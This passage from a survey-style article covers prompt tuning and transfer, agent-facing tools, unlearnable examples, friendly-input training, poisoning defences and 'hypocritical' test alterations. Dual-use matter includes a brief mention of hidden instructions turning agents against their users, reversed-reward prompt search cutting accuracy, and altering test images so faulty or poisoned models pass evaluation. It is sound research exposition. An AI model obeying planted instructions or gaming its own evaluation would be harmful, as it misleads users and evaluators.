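| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 52.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 64.1 |
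| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 65.2 |

On Qwen3 8B, GEPA beat GRPO by an average of six points. It used between about 1,800 and 7,100 runs per task, mostly for validation, while GRPO used 24,000. But nearly all of GEPA's lead comes from the two document-search tasks. On the other four, its average lead is less than one point, and GRPO won clearly on AIME.

The two methods also learned from different information. GRPO got a score for each attempt, while GEPA also got written feedback on what had gone wrong. GEPA is designed to use this feedback, which is a good reason to choose it when such feedback exists. But the comparison doesn't show whether changing a prompt is better than changing weights when both methods have the same information.

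### Which models still benefit

The information in a tuned prompt might be redundant for a better model. The 2026 evidence on this is mixed, and most of it comes from small or inexpensive models.

Lesort and colleagues tested six tuning methods, including GEPA, on eight models. The task was to find the winning moves in chess puzzles, with 559 puzzles for tuning and another 559 for testing. Every model started with the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Four of the eight improved significantly with at least one method. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, going from 26.3% to 33.9%.

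GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2, which started highest at about 32%, did not improve significantly. One method, adding worked examples to the prompt, lowered Luna's score to 23.2%. But two of the weaker models, GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, didn't improve significantly either, so starting score alone doesn't explain which models improved. The significance tests don't correct for the number of comparisons, and DeepSeek V4 Pro counts as improved because of one method out of six.

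Lesort and colleagues then had three of the improved models play short games from standard openings. The tuned prompts did not significantly improve the average quality of their moves. A prompt tuned on puzzles, which always have a winning move, may not help much in positions without one.

Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, report much larger gains. They trained a small model to write prompts for gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, and rewarded it only for how well gpt-oss-20b did with them. The trained model is given ten questions, with gpt-oss-20b's responses and whether each was correct, and then writes one prompt for the whole task. The table gives gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on three sets of reasoning problems, with prompts by the trained model and by two much larger models that got the same instructions.

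| Problems | Starting prompt | Prompt by GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompt by Claude Opus 5 | Prompt by the trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata (puzzles) | 34.8% | 44.8% | 41.4% | 51.6% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (multi-step reasoning) | 15.3% | 23.0% | 22.2% | 27.5% |
| PlanBench (stacking blocks) | 5.2% | 43.5% | 58.1% | 46.6% |

The trained writer beat both large models on two of the three sets. A separate writer was trained on each kind of problem, while the large models had no such training. GEPA, with GPT-5.6 Sol writing the revisions, scored 50.8% on PlanBench, ahead of the trained writer but behind Claude Opus 5.

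Singhal and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting and chose problems on which it does much better at higher settings, because they expect prompts to work mostly by guiding the reasoning. A user might therefore get some of the same gain by raising the setting, though the responses would be longer. Comparing the tuned prompt at the low setting with the plain question at the high setting would show how much of the gain this recovers.

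Neither study tuned a prompt for one of the strongest models. In *RLPE*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 only wrote prompts. The strongest model in the chess study, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 55.4% of the puzzles and was also used only as a writer. It remains unknown whether the strongest models would still gain from a tuned prompt.

### Moving a tuned prompt to another model

A prompt that explains the task should help any model that can follow it, unlike one that exploits a particular model's habits. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had tuned on Qwen3 8B, a weaker model from another company. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0, about three-quarters of the gain from tuning the prompts on it directly.

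The chess prompts transferred less reliably. Lesort and colleagues tried 49 combinations of a prompt and a model it wasn't tuned for. The score rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt tuned on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain, but it lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. A prompt tuned on Jev, a small model that chooses from a list of legal moves, raised the scores of all seven others, and it helped DeepSeek V4 Pro more than any prompt tuned on DeepSeek itself. How much a prompt helps one model therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will transfer.

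Results from other studies are also mixed. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) tuned prompts for questions about images on three models and used them on a fourth, Qwen3.5-4B. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trained a prompt writer with Gemini 2.5 Flash and used it for the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a single narrow task. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tuned prompts for correcting grammar. The table includes one transfer from each study. Scores are comparable only within a row.

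| Study | Prompt tuned on | Model using it | Starting prompt | Transferred prompt | Model's own tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini | 53.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| Lesort and colleagues | Jev | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 17.6 | 16.3 |
| *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* | Three other models | Qwen3.5-4B | – | 71.5 to 73.1 | 75.0 |
| *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5 | 80.0 | – |
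| *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* | A Gemini model | Qwen3-8B | 50.7 | 23.6 | 52.3 |

In the last row, Qwen3-8B missed most of the errors it should have corrected when given the Gemini prompt, although the prompt was in plain language. The fourth study, *APO-DD* (2026), separated overlapping conversations in a chat log. Gemma-4-12B did worse with some prompts tuned for Qwen3.5-9B than with the simple prompt that the tuning had started from. So readable prompts can be specific to a model too, and anyone who changes models should test the old prompt against a simple one before keeping it.

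### Tools and websites shaped for agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses software, for instance by running programs or visiting websites, and reads the results before deciding what to do next. The owners of that software therefore write part of the agent's input. They choose what the documentation and error messages contain and which actions are available, and these choices can help every agent that uses the software.

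In an early experiment, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether access to documentation helped an agent write programs for a new AMD chip. The agent, based on the 2024 model GPT-4o, could revise each program up to ten times after seeing compiler errors and speed measurements. Its programs used an average of 4.25% of the capacity of the chip's vector unit, which processes many numbers at once. When the agent could also retrieve passages from technical manuals, the average rose to 16.33%.

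They then used GEPA to put such knowledge into the prompt. During tuning, each compiler error triggered a search for the relevant part of the manual, and the lessons went into the next version of the instructions. With one of these prompts, the agent reached 26.85% without looking anything up. GEPA had tuned this prompt on the same programs it was tested on, so the figure doesn't show how well it would work on new ones. But the chip's owner could use the idea by including the relevant advice in the error message.

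An interface can also prevent invalid answers by restricting a model's choices. In the chess study, every model got a list of the legal moves, yet 9.0% of Muse Spark's answers were illegal moves or in a form that the program couldn't read. Jev picks a move from the list instead of writing one, so it made no such errors. It still had to find the best move, though, and solved only 7.3% of the puzzles.

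Small details of the instructions can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA with the reward reversed, so that it searched for instructions that lower accuracy without contradicting the task. The instructions it found added irrelevant trivia and cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model ended by copying the placeholder text from the answer format instead of filling in its answer. A tool's owner could cause the same failure by accident with a badly placed example in cluttered documentation.

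A website owner could tune pages like a prompt, by giving an agent sample tasks, seeing where it fails and changing the labels or error messages. But visitors bring many tasks, and the owner may not know what counts as success for each. A page tuned with one agent on one set of tasks would need testing with other agents and tasks, as a prompt does.

Text that an agent reads for help can also contain hostile instructions. The AI Now Institute's *Friendly Fire* reports an attack that turns agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI against the people using them for defence.

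## Altered training data: when low loss helps learning and when it prevents it

Most of the helpers described so far, from amicable aid to tuned prompts, do not change the receiver's weights. A helper can also alter the examples that a model learns from, but lowering the loss on those examples can hinder learning. The loss determines how far training changes the weights, so an example whose loss is already close to zero hardly changes them.

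In the logistic classifier from the first section, each training step changes the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the label. For an example with the label +1 and a score of −0.5, 1 − p is 0.62. At a score of +5, it is 0.007, about ninety times less. Altering an example to raise its score improves the classifier's answer on that example, but the classifier learns less from it and will do no better on the next, unaltered example.

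### Photographs that a model can't learn from

Some people want to stop models from learning from their data. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) used low loss to protect photographs that people post online from companies that train models on them without permission. The owner can alter the photographs once, before uploading them, and has no control over the training.

The method solves a minimisation with two levels:

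Choose the θ that minimises the average, over the images, of the smallest L(f(x + δ), y) that any permitted δ can produce.

Here θ stands for the weights of a practice network f, and δ for the noise added to an image. Adversarial training has the same two levels, but its inner level maximizes the loss over δ. For CIFAR-10, the program works as follows.

1. It trains a ResNet-18 for ten steps on the images with their current noise.
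2. It holds the weights fixed and adjusts the noise on every image with 20 steps of reversed PGD, within a budget of 8/255.
3. It repeats both steps until the network gets fewer than 1% of the noisy images wrong.

The training in step 1 has to be brief, presumably because a network that trained for longer would learn what the objects look like, and the noise would have little loss left to remove. The program can also make one pattern per category, which is cheaper. A company then trains a new network on the altered images, and the test uses clean ones. These are the results for ResNet-18:

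| Images | Trained on clean images | Separate noise for each image | One pattern per category | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96% | 8.2% | 9.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 19.9% | 16.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71% | 14.8% | 4.0% | 1% |

The noise also worked on three architectures that weren't used to design it. VGG-11 was the least affected, but it still reached only 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each image had its own noise.

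### What the network learns instead

Huang and colleagues argue that when each image has its own noise, the network does not learn from the altered images because their loss is already low. When all the images in a category share one pattern, they argue, the network learns to recognise the pattern instead of the object. This is label leakage in the training data. The test images don't contain the pattern, so what the network has learned does not help it classify them.

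Low loss at the start doesn't seem necessary to prevent learning. Huang and colleagues also gave each category a pattern of random noise that was not tuned to lower the loss. A network trained on these images learned something useful for about 15 passes through the data, but then its accuracy on clean images collapsed. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) notes that adversarial examples can also spoil training if the attacker uses 250 steps of PGD, but not 20. It also cites research suggesting that unlearnable examples work by embedding invisible shortcuts, and it builds its own unlearnable data using only linear classifiers. A reliable link between the noise and the label therefore probably matters more than low initial loss. Once the network has learned that link, its loss is low, so further training does little to make it learn what the object looks like.

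### How much protection the owner gets

In practice, a company will have many photographs that nobody has altered. Huang and colleagues tested this situation by adding noise to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The network reached 86.85% accuracy, compared with 84.30% when it trained on the clean 20% alone. The altered images therefore added only about 2.5 points, but they did not harm what the network learned from the clean ones.

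This may be enough for someone who only wants to keep their own face out of a model. In a face recognition test, Huang and colleagues altered all the training photographs of 50 people out of 10,575. They designed the noise using photographs of 100 other people, as a real user might have to. The model recognised the 50 people in 16% of new, clean photographs, compared with 86% for everybody else. However, it could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned to compare faces from the other 10,525 people. Judging by the CIFAR-10 result, a company with a few old, unaltered photographs of somebody could probably learn from those as well.

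A developer who suspects that the data contains this noise can also train the network adversarially. Huang and colleagues reported in their original paper that this restored accuracy on the altered CIFAR-10 images to about 85%. This may be because the attacker in adversarial training can undo the noise. In the logistic example, if the noise raises an example's score by 1 and the attacker has the same budget, the attacker can lower the score by 1 again, which leaves the example no easier than before. Noise of 24/255, three times the usual limit, still kept the network's accuracy down to 79%, but such large changes are more likely to be visible.

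The noise may cause little of the remaining loss of accuracy. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reports that a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reaches 94.45% accuracy with ordinary training and 85.10% with adversarial training at a budget of 8/255. The developer therefore gets most of the protected information, with roughly the loss of accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

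Several groups have since designed noise to withstand adversarial training. According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, some of these methods fail once the developer's budget reaches half the budget of the noise. Another works only against large budgets and has no effect on ordinary training. The owner has to choose the noise before uploading the data, without knowing which budget a developer will use.

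*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on its altered images reached only 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% below ordinary training on the originals. That gap includes the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, which was about nine points in the CIFAR-10 figures above.

Developers can also use pretraining, which *When Priors Backfire* (2026) identifies as a weakness of unlearnable examples. This is plausible because a network that can already recognise objects relies less on shortcuts. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) proposes a countermeasure that alters the training images further. Pretraining may be the more serious problem for owners, since many developers already start from a pretrained model and would weaken the protection without trying to.

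### Friendly inputs as a fault to remove

A developer can also use friendly inputs to make a model more robust, as long as the training doesn't simply reward the model for its low loss on them. Li and colleagues observe that a tiny change to an ordinary image can make the loss fall very sharply. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 test images, the average loss fell from about 0.2 to almost zero. They treat this as a fault, because a model that reacts so strongly to a small helpful change will probably react strongly to a small harmful one.

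For the logistic classifier, this is exactly true, because a helper and an attacker can move the score equally far. If training makes the weights smaller, it reduces both how far the helper can raise the score and how far the attacker can lower it.

Li and colleagues first trained deep networks to give nearly the same output for an image and its friendly version, which they call "collaborative". Although these networks never saw an attack during training, they became much more resistant to PGD attacks than ordinary networks, which scored about 0% under these attacks. They were still clearly less resistant than networks trained with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for an image and a nearby version of it.

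Squeeze Training combines friendly and adversarial inputs:

Choose the weights that minimise the average of L(f(x), y) + β × D(f(x′), f(x″)).

D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and β sets the weight given to this distance (6 for CIFAR-10). The images x′ and x″ are the two versions of x within the budget whose outputs differ most, provided that the model gives the label at least as much probability on x′ as on x, and at most as much on x″. This makes x′ friendly and x″ adversarial. The nearby version that TRADES uses can also be friendly, but Li and colleagues found that it was friendly less than half the time, and less and less often as training went on.

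### Friendly inputs as a target

Dong and colleagues use friendly inputs for a different purpose. If a network gets the original image wrong, TRADES teaches it to repeat the mistake on the attacked one. They therefore replace the original with an inverse adversarial example, which the network is more likely to get right:

Choose the weights that minimise the average of L(f(x̂), y) + λ × KL(p, f(x̂)).

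Here x̂ is the attacked image, and p is the network's output for the friendly version, averaged with its outputs from earlier in training. KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ is the weight of the KL term in the total. The friendly version uses the shared change for each category described earlier, with a budget of 4/255, half the attacker's. The program updates each shared change with a single step per batch, so a pass through CIFAR-10 takes 2.20 minutes, slightly less than the 2.57 minutes with TRADES.

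Both groups tested ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255 and ran TRADES themselves for comparison. The attack in the table is AutoAttack.

| Images | Study | Clean, TRADES | Clean, new method | Attacked, TRADES | Attacked, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues | 82.41% | 83.10% | 49.37% | 50.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dong and colleagues | 82.45% | 85.01% | 48.88% | 49.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | Li and colleagues | 57.94% | 58.44% | 24.71% | 25.61% |
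| CIFAR-100 | Dong and colleagues | 54.36% | 59.55% | 23.14% | 25.73% |
| SVHN | Li and colleagues | 90.20% | 90.68% | 49.51% | 50.54% |
| SVHN | Dong and colleagues | 90.63% | 93.28% | 52.62% | 52.45% |

Squeeze Training improves accuracy under attack by about one point on all three sets, a small gain but larger than the variation between Li and colleagues' seven training runs. Dong and colleagues' method mainly improves accuracy on clean images. Its largest gain under attack is 2.6 points, on CIFAR-100, partly because their TRADES network did worse than Li and colleagues' TRADES network. Compared with the stronger network, the gain is about one point. Their CIFAR-10 network was also less robust than a TRADES network to attacks larger than 8/255.

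It is unclear how much of Dong and colleagues' gain requires friendly inputs. The friendly version makes the network more confident in the label, but the formula already contains the label. What p adds may be the probabilities of the other categories, for instance that a certain cat looks slightly like a dog. Replacing p with a fixed target, say 90% on the label and the rest spread evenly, would show whether those probabilities contribute to the gain.

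The two methods could also affect later helpers differently. Squeeze Training makes a model respond less to small changes of any kind, so a well-meaning helper should find the model harder to influence. Dong and colleagues report that their network still responds readily to friendly changes but is less susceptible to attacks than a TRADES network.

### Noise that breaks poisoned data

In data poisoning, an attacker slightly changes a few training images so that the trained model makes a particular mistake, such as labelling one chosen photograph of a dog as a frog. The altered images look normal and have correct labels. In gradient matching, a powerful version, the attacker designs these images so that training on them changes the weights in nearly the same way as training on the chosen photograph with the wrong label.

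Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, point out that such images have to be very precise, so disturbing them should ruin the attack. The developer doesn't know which images are poisoned and has to disturb all of them without losing what they teach. After five passes of training, the program solves this problem once for every image:

Choose the δ within the budget that minimises KL(f(x + δ), f(x)) − λ × (size of δ).

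Friendly noise is the largest change to an image that leaves the network's output almost the same. Despite its name, it is not a friendly input in the sense used here, because it is not designed to lower the loss. It is closer to the harmless changes described in the first section, which cancel out in the score. The developer adds this noise to each image for the rest of training, along with new random noise on every pass.

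Liu and colleagues tested the defence on 20 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, each with 1% of its training images altered by gradient matching. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 15 of the 20. The full defence, using random noise that moved each value up or down by a fixed amount, stopped the attack in all 20 and lowered test accuracy from 93.50% to 91.52%. The defence also reduced the success rate of Sleeper Agent, an attack that makes the model misclassify images containing a hidden trigger, from 83% to 22%, or to about 31% when the attacker prepared for the defence.

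Friendly noise may contribute less to the defence than its name suggests. With friendly noise alone, two of the 20 gradient-matching attacks succeeded. Random noise alone, drawn evenly from a range twice as wide as in the full defence, stopped all of them and left accuracy at 91.61%, slightly better than the full defence. The other two types of random noise lowered accuracy by over two points more when used alone, so friendly noise may help mainly when the random noise is of a damaging kind. With 20 trials, a difference of one or two successful attacks is weak evidence.

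### The mildest attack that still works

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, use "friendly" in yet another sense. Their friendly adversarial training uses inputs that do fool the model, but only just:

Among the permitted inputs that the model gets wrong by at least a small margin, choose the one with the lowest loss.

Ordinary adversarial training chooses the input with the highest loss. Early in training, this can push a cat image so far into the dog images that the network can't learn to separate the two. In the logistic example, a full attack lowers the score of an image labeled +1 from +0.5 to −0.5, while the friendly version stops just below 0. If the image starts at +3, no permitted change fools the classifier, so the program uses the full attack, which lowers the score to +2.

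The program runs PGD as usual but stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image, or up to three steps later. As the model becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to cause an error, so the training examples automatically get harder.

On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet trained this way classified 89.34% of clean images correctly, compared with 87.30% for standard adversarial training. Accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack was similar (46.13% and 45.80%). When Zhang and colleagues doubled the training budget to 16/255, the network scored 87.00% on clean images and 49.86% under attack. They took the figures for standard training from an earlier paper and did not use AutoAttack, so their results aren't comparable with those in the table above.

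These inputs are adversarial examples by the definition used here, with one exception. If an image already has a score of −0.5, the formula gives a version with a score just below 0, which has a lower loss than the original. The program doesn't do this, and in its strictest setting it leaves such an image unchanged.

### A teacher who chooses the examples

A helper that knows the right rule may not need to alter any examples, because it can choose which ones the learner gets. Choosing examples this way is called machine teaching. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) explains it with a learner that has to find a cutoff between 0 and 1. Numbers below the cutoff are labeled −1, and the rest +1. Suppose the true cutoff is 0.37 and the learner has to find it to within 0.01.

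With random examples, the learner needs on the order of 100. Neighbouring points are then about 0.01 apart on average, and the cut could be anywhere between the last −1 and the first +1. A learner that can choose which points to have labelled needs only seven. It chooses 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.375, and each label halves the remaining range. After seven labels, the range is 1/128, or about 0.008.

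A teacher needs only two examples, 0.365 with the label −1 and 0.375 with the label +1. A learner that places its threshold halfway between them gets exactly 0.37. The teacher can increase precision without adding examples by moving the two points closer together.

| Who chooses the examples | To within 0.01 | To within 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| The learner | about 7 | about 10 |
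| The teacher | 2 | 2 |

The teacher could do even better by telling the learner "0.37". *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) rules this out by requiring the teacher to use only examples. Even so, the two points more or less give the learner the answer. But unlike a leaked label, this answer is a rule that the learner can use on its own to label every other number on the line.

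*Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) describes a teacher who knows both the truth and the inner workings of the learning algorithm. How much the teacher needs to know about the learner depends on the examples. *One-shot Machine Teaching* (2022) requires only that the true cut be halfway between the two points for this learner, so 0.17 and 0.57 would work as well as the closer pair. But if the learner instead places its cut at the lowest number labelled +1, the wide pair leads it to 0.57, an error of 0.2. With the close pair, any learner that uses a single cut and fits both examples ends up within 0.005 of the true cut. A teacher who is unsure about the learner should therefore choose the close pair.

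A teacher can use the same knowledge to mislead the learner. A learner that picks the midpoint between two examples will arrive at 0.68 if it is given 0.36 labeled −1 and 1 labeled +1, although both labels are correct. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* notes that the theory also covers attackers who poison training data. Checking the labels would not reveal this attack or the noise in an unlearnable photograph.

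No simple formula gives the weights a neural network learns from a set of examples, and those weights also depend on the starting weights and the order of the examples. A teacher can instead train a practice network, as Huang and colleagues did, and the noise they made with it worked on other architectures too. But a teacher has to get a network to learn the right thing, not just stop it from learning as their noise did.

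Recent research on teaching relaxes some assumptions of the threshold example. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) considers learners that make mistakes when working out which rules fit the examples. Its algorithm calculates how likely such a learner is to learn a rule close to the right one, so the teacher can compare sets of examples.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) is about an agent that learns which outcomes are good from a teacher, who chooses both the environments and the feedback the agent gets in them. Finding a small set of lessons that also works in environments the teacher has never seen is very difficult, so the method minimises the loss in known environments and relies on the lessons carrying over to new ones.

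*What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) compares several rules for picking a few examples of a category with the choices of human teachers, using neural networks to measure how similar the images are. Transformers matched people's choices better than did convolutional networks, the older type used in most of the image experiments above. This result doesn't show whether the examples people pick would also train a network well.

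## Test images altered so that a poor model passes its evaluation

After a developer trains a model, somebody has to test it on labelled examples it hasn't seen. If a helper alters those examples to lower the model's loss, its score rises but the model doesn't improve. Tao and colleagues call such a helper a false friend, because a buyer who trusts the score may use a faulty model.

### What counts as a hypocritical example

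A hypocritical example is an input that the model gets wrong, altered within the budget ε so that the model gets it right. The definition assumes that a change this small doesn't alter what the picture shows, so the label is still correct and a person checking the test set for labelling errors will find none.

Tao and colleagues made these examples with reversed PGD, using 20 steps of up to 2/255 per pixel within a total budget of 8/255.

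### One good network and four useless ones

Tao and colleagues wanted to know whether a false friend could hide the faults of really bad models, so they made some. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in four ways and left a fifth untrained:

- **Random pixels.** They replaced every training image with noise and kept the labels, as might happen with a broken camera.
- **Wrong labels.** They replaced the labels with random ones. With ten categories, a random label is correct a tenth of the time, so about 90% were wrong.
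- **Poisoned images.** They changed each image slightly so that an ordinary network would mistake it for a particular other category, but kept the correct label. A network trained on these images learns to rely on the faint pattern, which points to the wrong category in clean images.
- **Clean images** with correct labels.

The table shows how each network did on the test images, as Tao and colleagues report it.

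| Training data | Accuracy, untouched test images | Accuracy, altered test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 82.6% |
| Random pixels | 8.6% | 99.8% |
| Wrong labels | 9.8% | 100.0% |
| Poisoned images | 11.1% | 100.0% |
| Clean images | 94.4% | 100.0% |

If a buyer requires 99.9% accuracy, all five networks fail on the untouched images, but the last three pass on the altered ones. A useless network can also score as well as a good one on altered images. Before training, the simple network from the first section, a multilayer perceptron, rose from 8.56% to 99.56% when the images were altered, slightly above the 99.31% it reached after training on clean images.

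Untrained networks are harder to help when there are more categories. With altered images, an untrained ResNet-18 reached only 7.26% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 4.50% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories. But networks trained on wrong labels reached at least 99.8% on both. Training on wrong labels seems to make a network responsive enough for altered images to control its predictions, even though it learns nothing useful about the pictures.

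These results also matter for data poisoning. Critics have argued that a developer would notice an attack that ruins a whole model through its training data, because the test score would be low. Tao and colleagues reply that altering the test images too would hide the attack from the developer.

### How many errors a false friend can hide

Adversarially trained models react less to small changes, so they should also be harder to help. Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on PGD attacks, and it classified 84.08% of the clean test images correctly. Its accuracy was 51.98% after an attack and 96.92% after help. The share of its errors that help concealed is therefore

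(96.92 − 84.08) / (100 − 84.08) = 12.84 / 15.92, or about 81%.

The network misclassifies 1,592 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. A false friend can hide about 1,284 of these errors by altering the images, which leaves about 308 for the tester to find.

Tao and colleagues define four kinds of risk, each of which is a share of the test images:

- **Natural risk** is the ordinary error rate, here 15.92%.
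- **Adversarial risk** is the share of images for which some permitted change leads to a wrong answer.
- **Hypocritical risk** is the share for which some permitted change leads to the correct answer.
- **Stability risk** is the share for which some permitted change leads to a different answer, right or wrong.

Each risk can also be measured on only the images the model gets right, or only those it gets wrong. The 81% is the hypocritical risk on the images the network gets wrong, which is the figure a tester should worry about.

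Write N for the natural risk, A for the adversarial risk on the images that the model gets right, and H and S for the hypocritical and stability risks on those it gets wrong. The theorems then say:

Adversarial risk = N + (1 − N) × A

Hypocritical risk = 1 − N × (1 − H)

Stability risk = (1 − N) × A + N × S, where S is at least as large as H

The proofs mainly split the test images into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong. S can't be smaller than H because correcting a wrong answer always changes it, but S can be larger because some changes turn one wrong answer into another.

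For the PGD-trained network, the attack removed 32.10 of the 84.08 points of accuracy, so A is about 38%. The adversarial risk is 15.92 + 32.10 = 48.02%. The hypocritical risk over all images is 1 − 0.1592 × (1 − 0.8065), or 96.92%, which equals the accuracy on the helpfully altered images. The stability risk is at least 32.10 + 12.84 = 44.94%. PGD doesn't always find a change that works, so the true risks may be higher.

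H doesn't appear in the formula for adversarial risk. If the model already gets an image wrong, the attacker succeeds without changing it, whether or not a false friend could correct it. Two models can therefore have the same adversarial risk even if a false friend can hide every error of one and none of the other's. Training that only reduces adversarial risk may leave errors that a false friend can hide. Reducing stability risk is safer because stability risk includes the term N × S, and H can't exceed S.

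Training against attacks did reduce the share of errors that a false friend could hide, from 100% to 81%, probably because it made the network less sensitive to small changes in general. The share may have stayed so high because many of the remaining errors are near misses, which would fit the finding in the first section that the correct category is easier to reach than others.

### What the countermeasures cost

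TRADES, the method from the previous section that penalises differences in output, works on stability risk. Tao and colleagues also designed a method aimed only at false friends, called THRM (Trade-off for Hypocritical Risk Minimization):

Choose the weights that minimise the average of L(f(x), y) + λ × KL(f(x), f(x′)).

Here x′ is the lowest-loss version of x within the budget. If the network gets x wrong and x′ right, its two outputs differ and the KL term is large. Training can reduce this term by making the network give the same wrong answer on x′, or reduce both terms by making it get x right. This is close to Li and colleagues' first method, which they used against attacks.

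A third option is to change the architecture to an ℓ∞-distance net, in which each unit computes the largest gap between any of its inputs and the corresponding weight, then adds a constant. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no unit's output in any layer can change by more than ε. A false friend can therefore lower the wrong answer's score by at most ε and raise the correct answer's score by at most ε. If the wrong answer leads by 2ε or more, no permitted change can hide the error.

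Suppose the network gives "dog" a score of 0.30 and "cat" 0.20 for a picture of a cat. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, the dog score can fall only to 0.27 and the cat score can rise only to 0.23, so the network's answer is still "dog".

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. All the networks are ResNet-18s except the last.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy after help | Errors hidden |
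|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 0.00% | 100.00% | 100% |
| PGD | 84.08% | 51.98% | 96.92% | 81% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 81.05% | 53.32% | 95.17% | 75% |
| THRM, λ = 40 | 81.19% | 40.80% | 94.18% | 69% |
| TRADES, λ = 60 | 69.24% | 49.70% | 82.97% | 45% |
| THRM, λ = 100 | 73.65% | 43.56% | 85.85% | 46% |
| ℓ∞-distance net | 56.66% | 37.24% | 77.06% | 47% |

A developer has to give up at least 20 points of accuracy to keep a false friend from hiding more than about half of the errors. THRM loses less accuracy than TRADES for the same protection, but its networks resist attacks less well. The difference in accuracy is larger when there are more categories. On CIFAR-100, a false friend could hide about 55% of the errors of either a THRM network with 70.57% accuracy or a TRADES network with 54.60%.

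Tao and colleagues use an invented task to show why accuracy and protection can conflict. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into intervals of length ε. In every second interval, all the labels are +1, and in the others, a quarter are +1 and the rest are −1. The most accurate classifier predicts +1 in the first kind of interval and −1 in the second, and is wrong an eighth of the time. But every input is within ε of an interval where this classifier makes the other prediction, so a false friend can hide every error. A classifier that always predicts +1 is wrong three-eighths of the time, but its errors can't be hidden, because its prediction never changes.

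The percentage of hidden errors can make a countermeasure look better than it is. On the 10,000 test images, a false friend can hide all 562 of the ordinary network's errors and 1,220 of the 2,635 made by the THRM network with λ = 100. This raises the ordinary network's score by 5.6 points and the THRM network's by 12.2, so the tester's estimate of accuracy is further off with THRM. On CIFAR-100, where the ordinary network makes many more errors, THRM does reduce the gap between the score and the true accuracy, from 23.2 points to 11.4, but it also lowers clean accuracy by 14 points.

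The figures also depend on how well the false friend searches. Using C&W, another standard attack method, Tao and colleagues could hide 83% of the PGD-trained network's errors instead of 81%, and 74% instead of 69% for THRM with λ = 40. Only the ℓ∞-distance net has a guarantee. Under Tao and colleagues' bound, a false friend could hide at most 62.76% of its errors, so only about 37% are guaranteed to be safe from any attack, although they write that nearly half are.

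Developers have to apply all of these countermeasures during training. A developer who wants a bad model to pass has no reason to do so. An honest developer with bad data may not be able to, since Tao and colleagues note that adversarial training has trouble fitting random pixels or wrong labels. It does work on poisoned images, where PGD training raised clean accuracy from 11.13% to 82.65%, so the main benefit there is a better model. However, *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) shows that hypocritical changes to the training data can defeat adversarial training.

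### Who could do this

In Tao and colleagues' experiments, the false friend has the finished model's weights, the correct labels and the ability to change the test images. Few people would have all three. Tao and colleagues mention people who post pictures on the internet, where many test sets come from. But somebody who posts a picture before a model exists can't compute that model's gradient, and usually won't know which models will be tested on the picture or who will test them.

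Their second scenario involves self-driving cars, which must pass a test on designated routes in Beijing before they get a permit. A false friend disguised as a road cleaner could alter a stop sign along the route. They would need the weights of the car's model and a change that works from every angle and in any weather. The printed patches described earlier show that such a change is partly possible, but they were easy to see. Tao and colleagues tested only digital images and made a separate change for each one.

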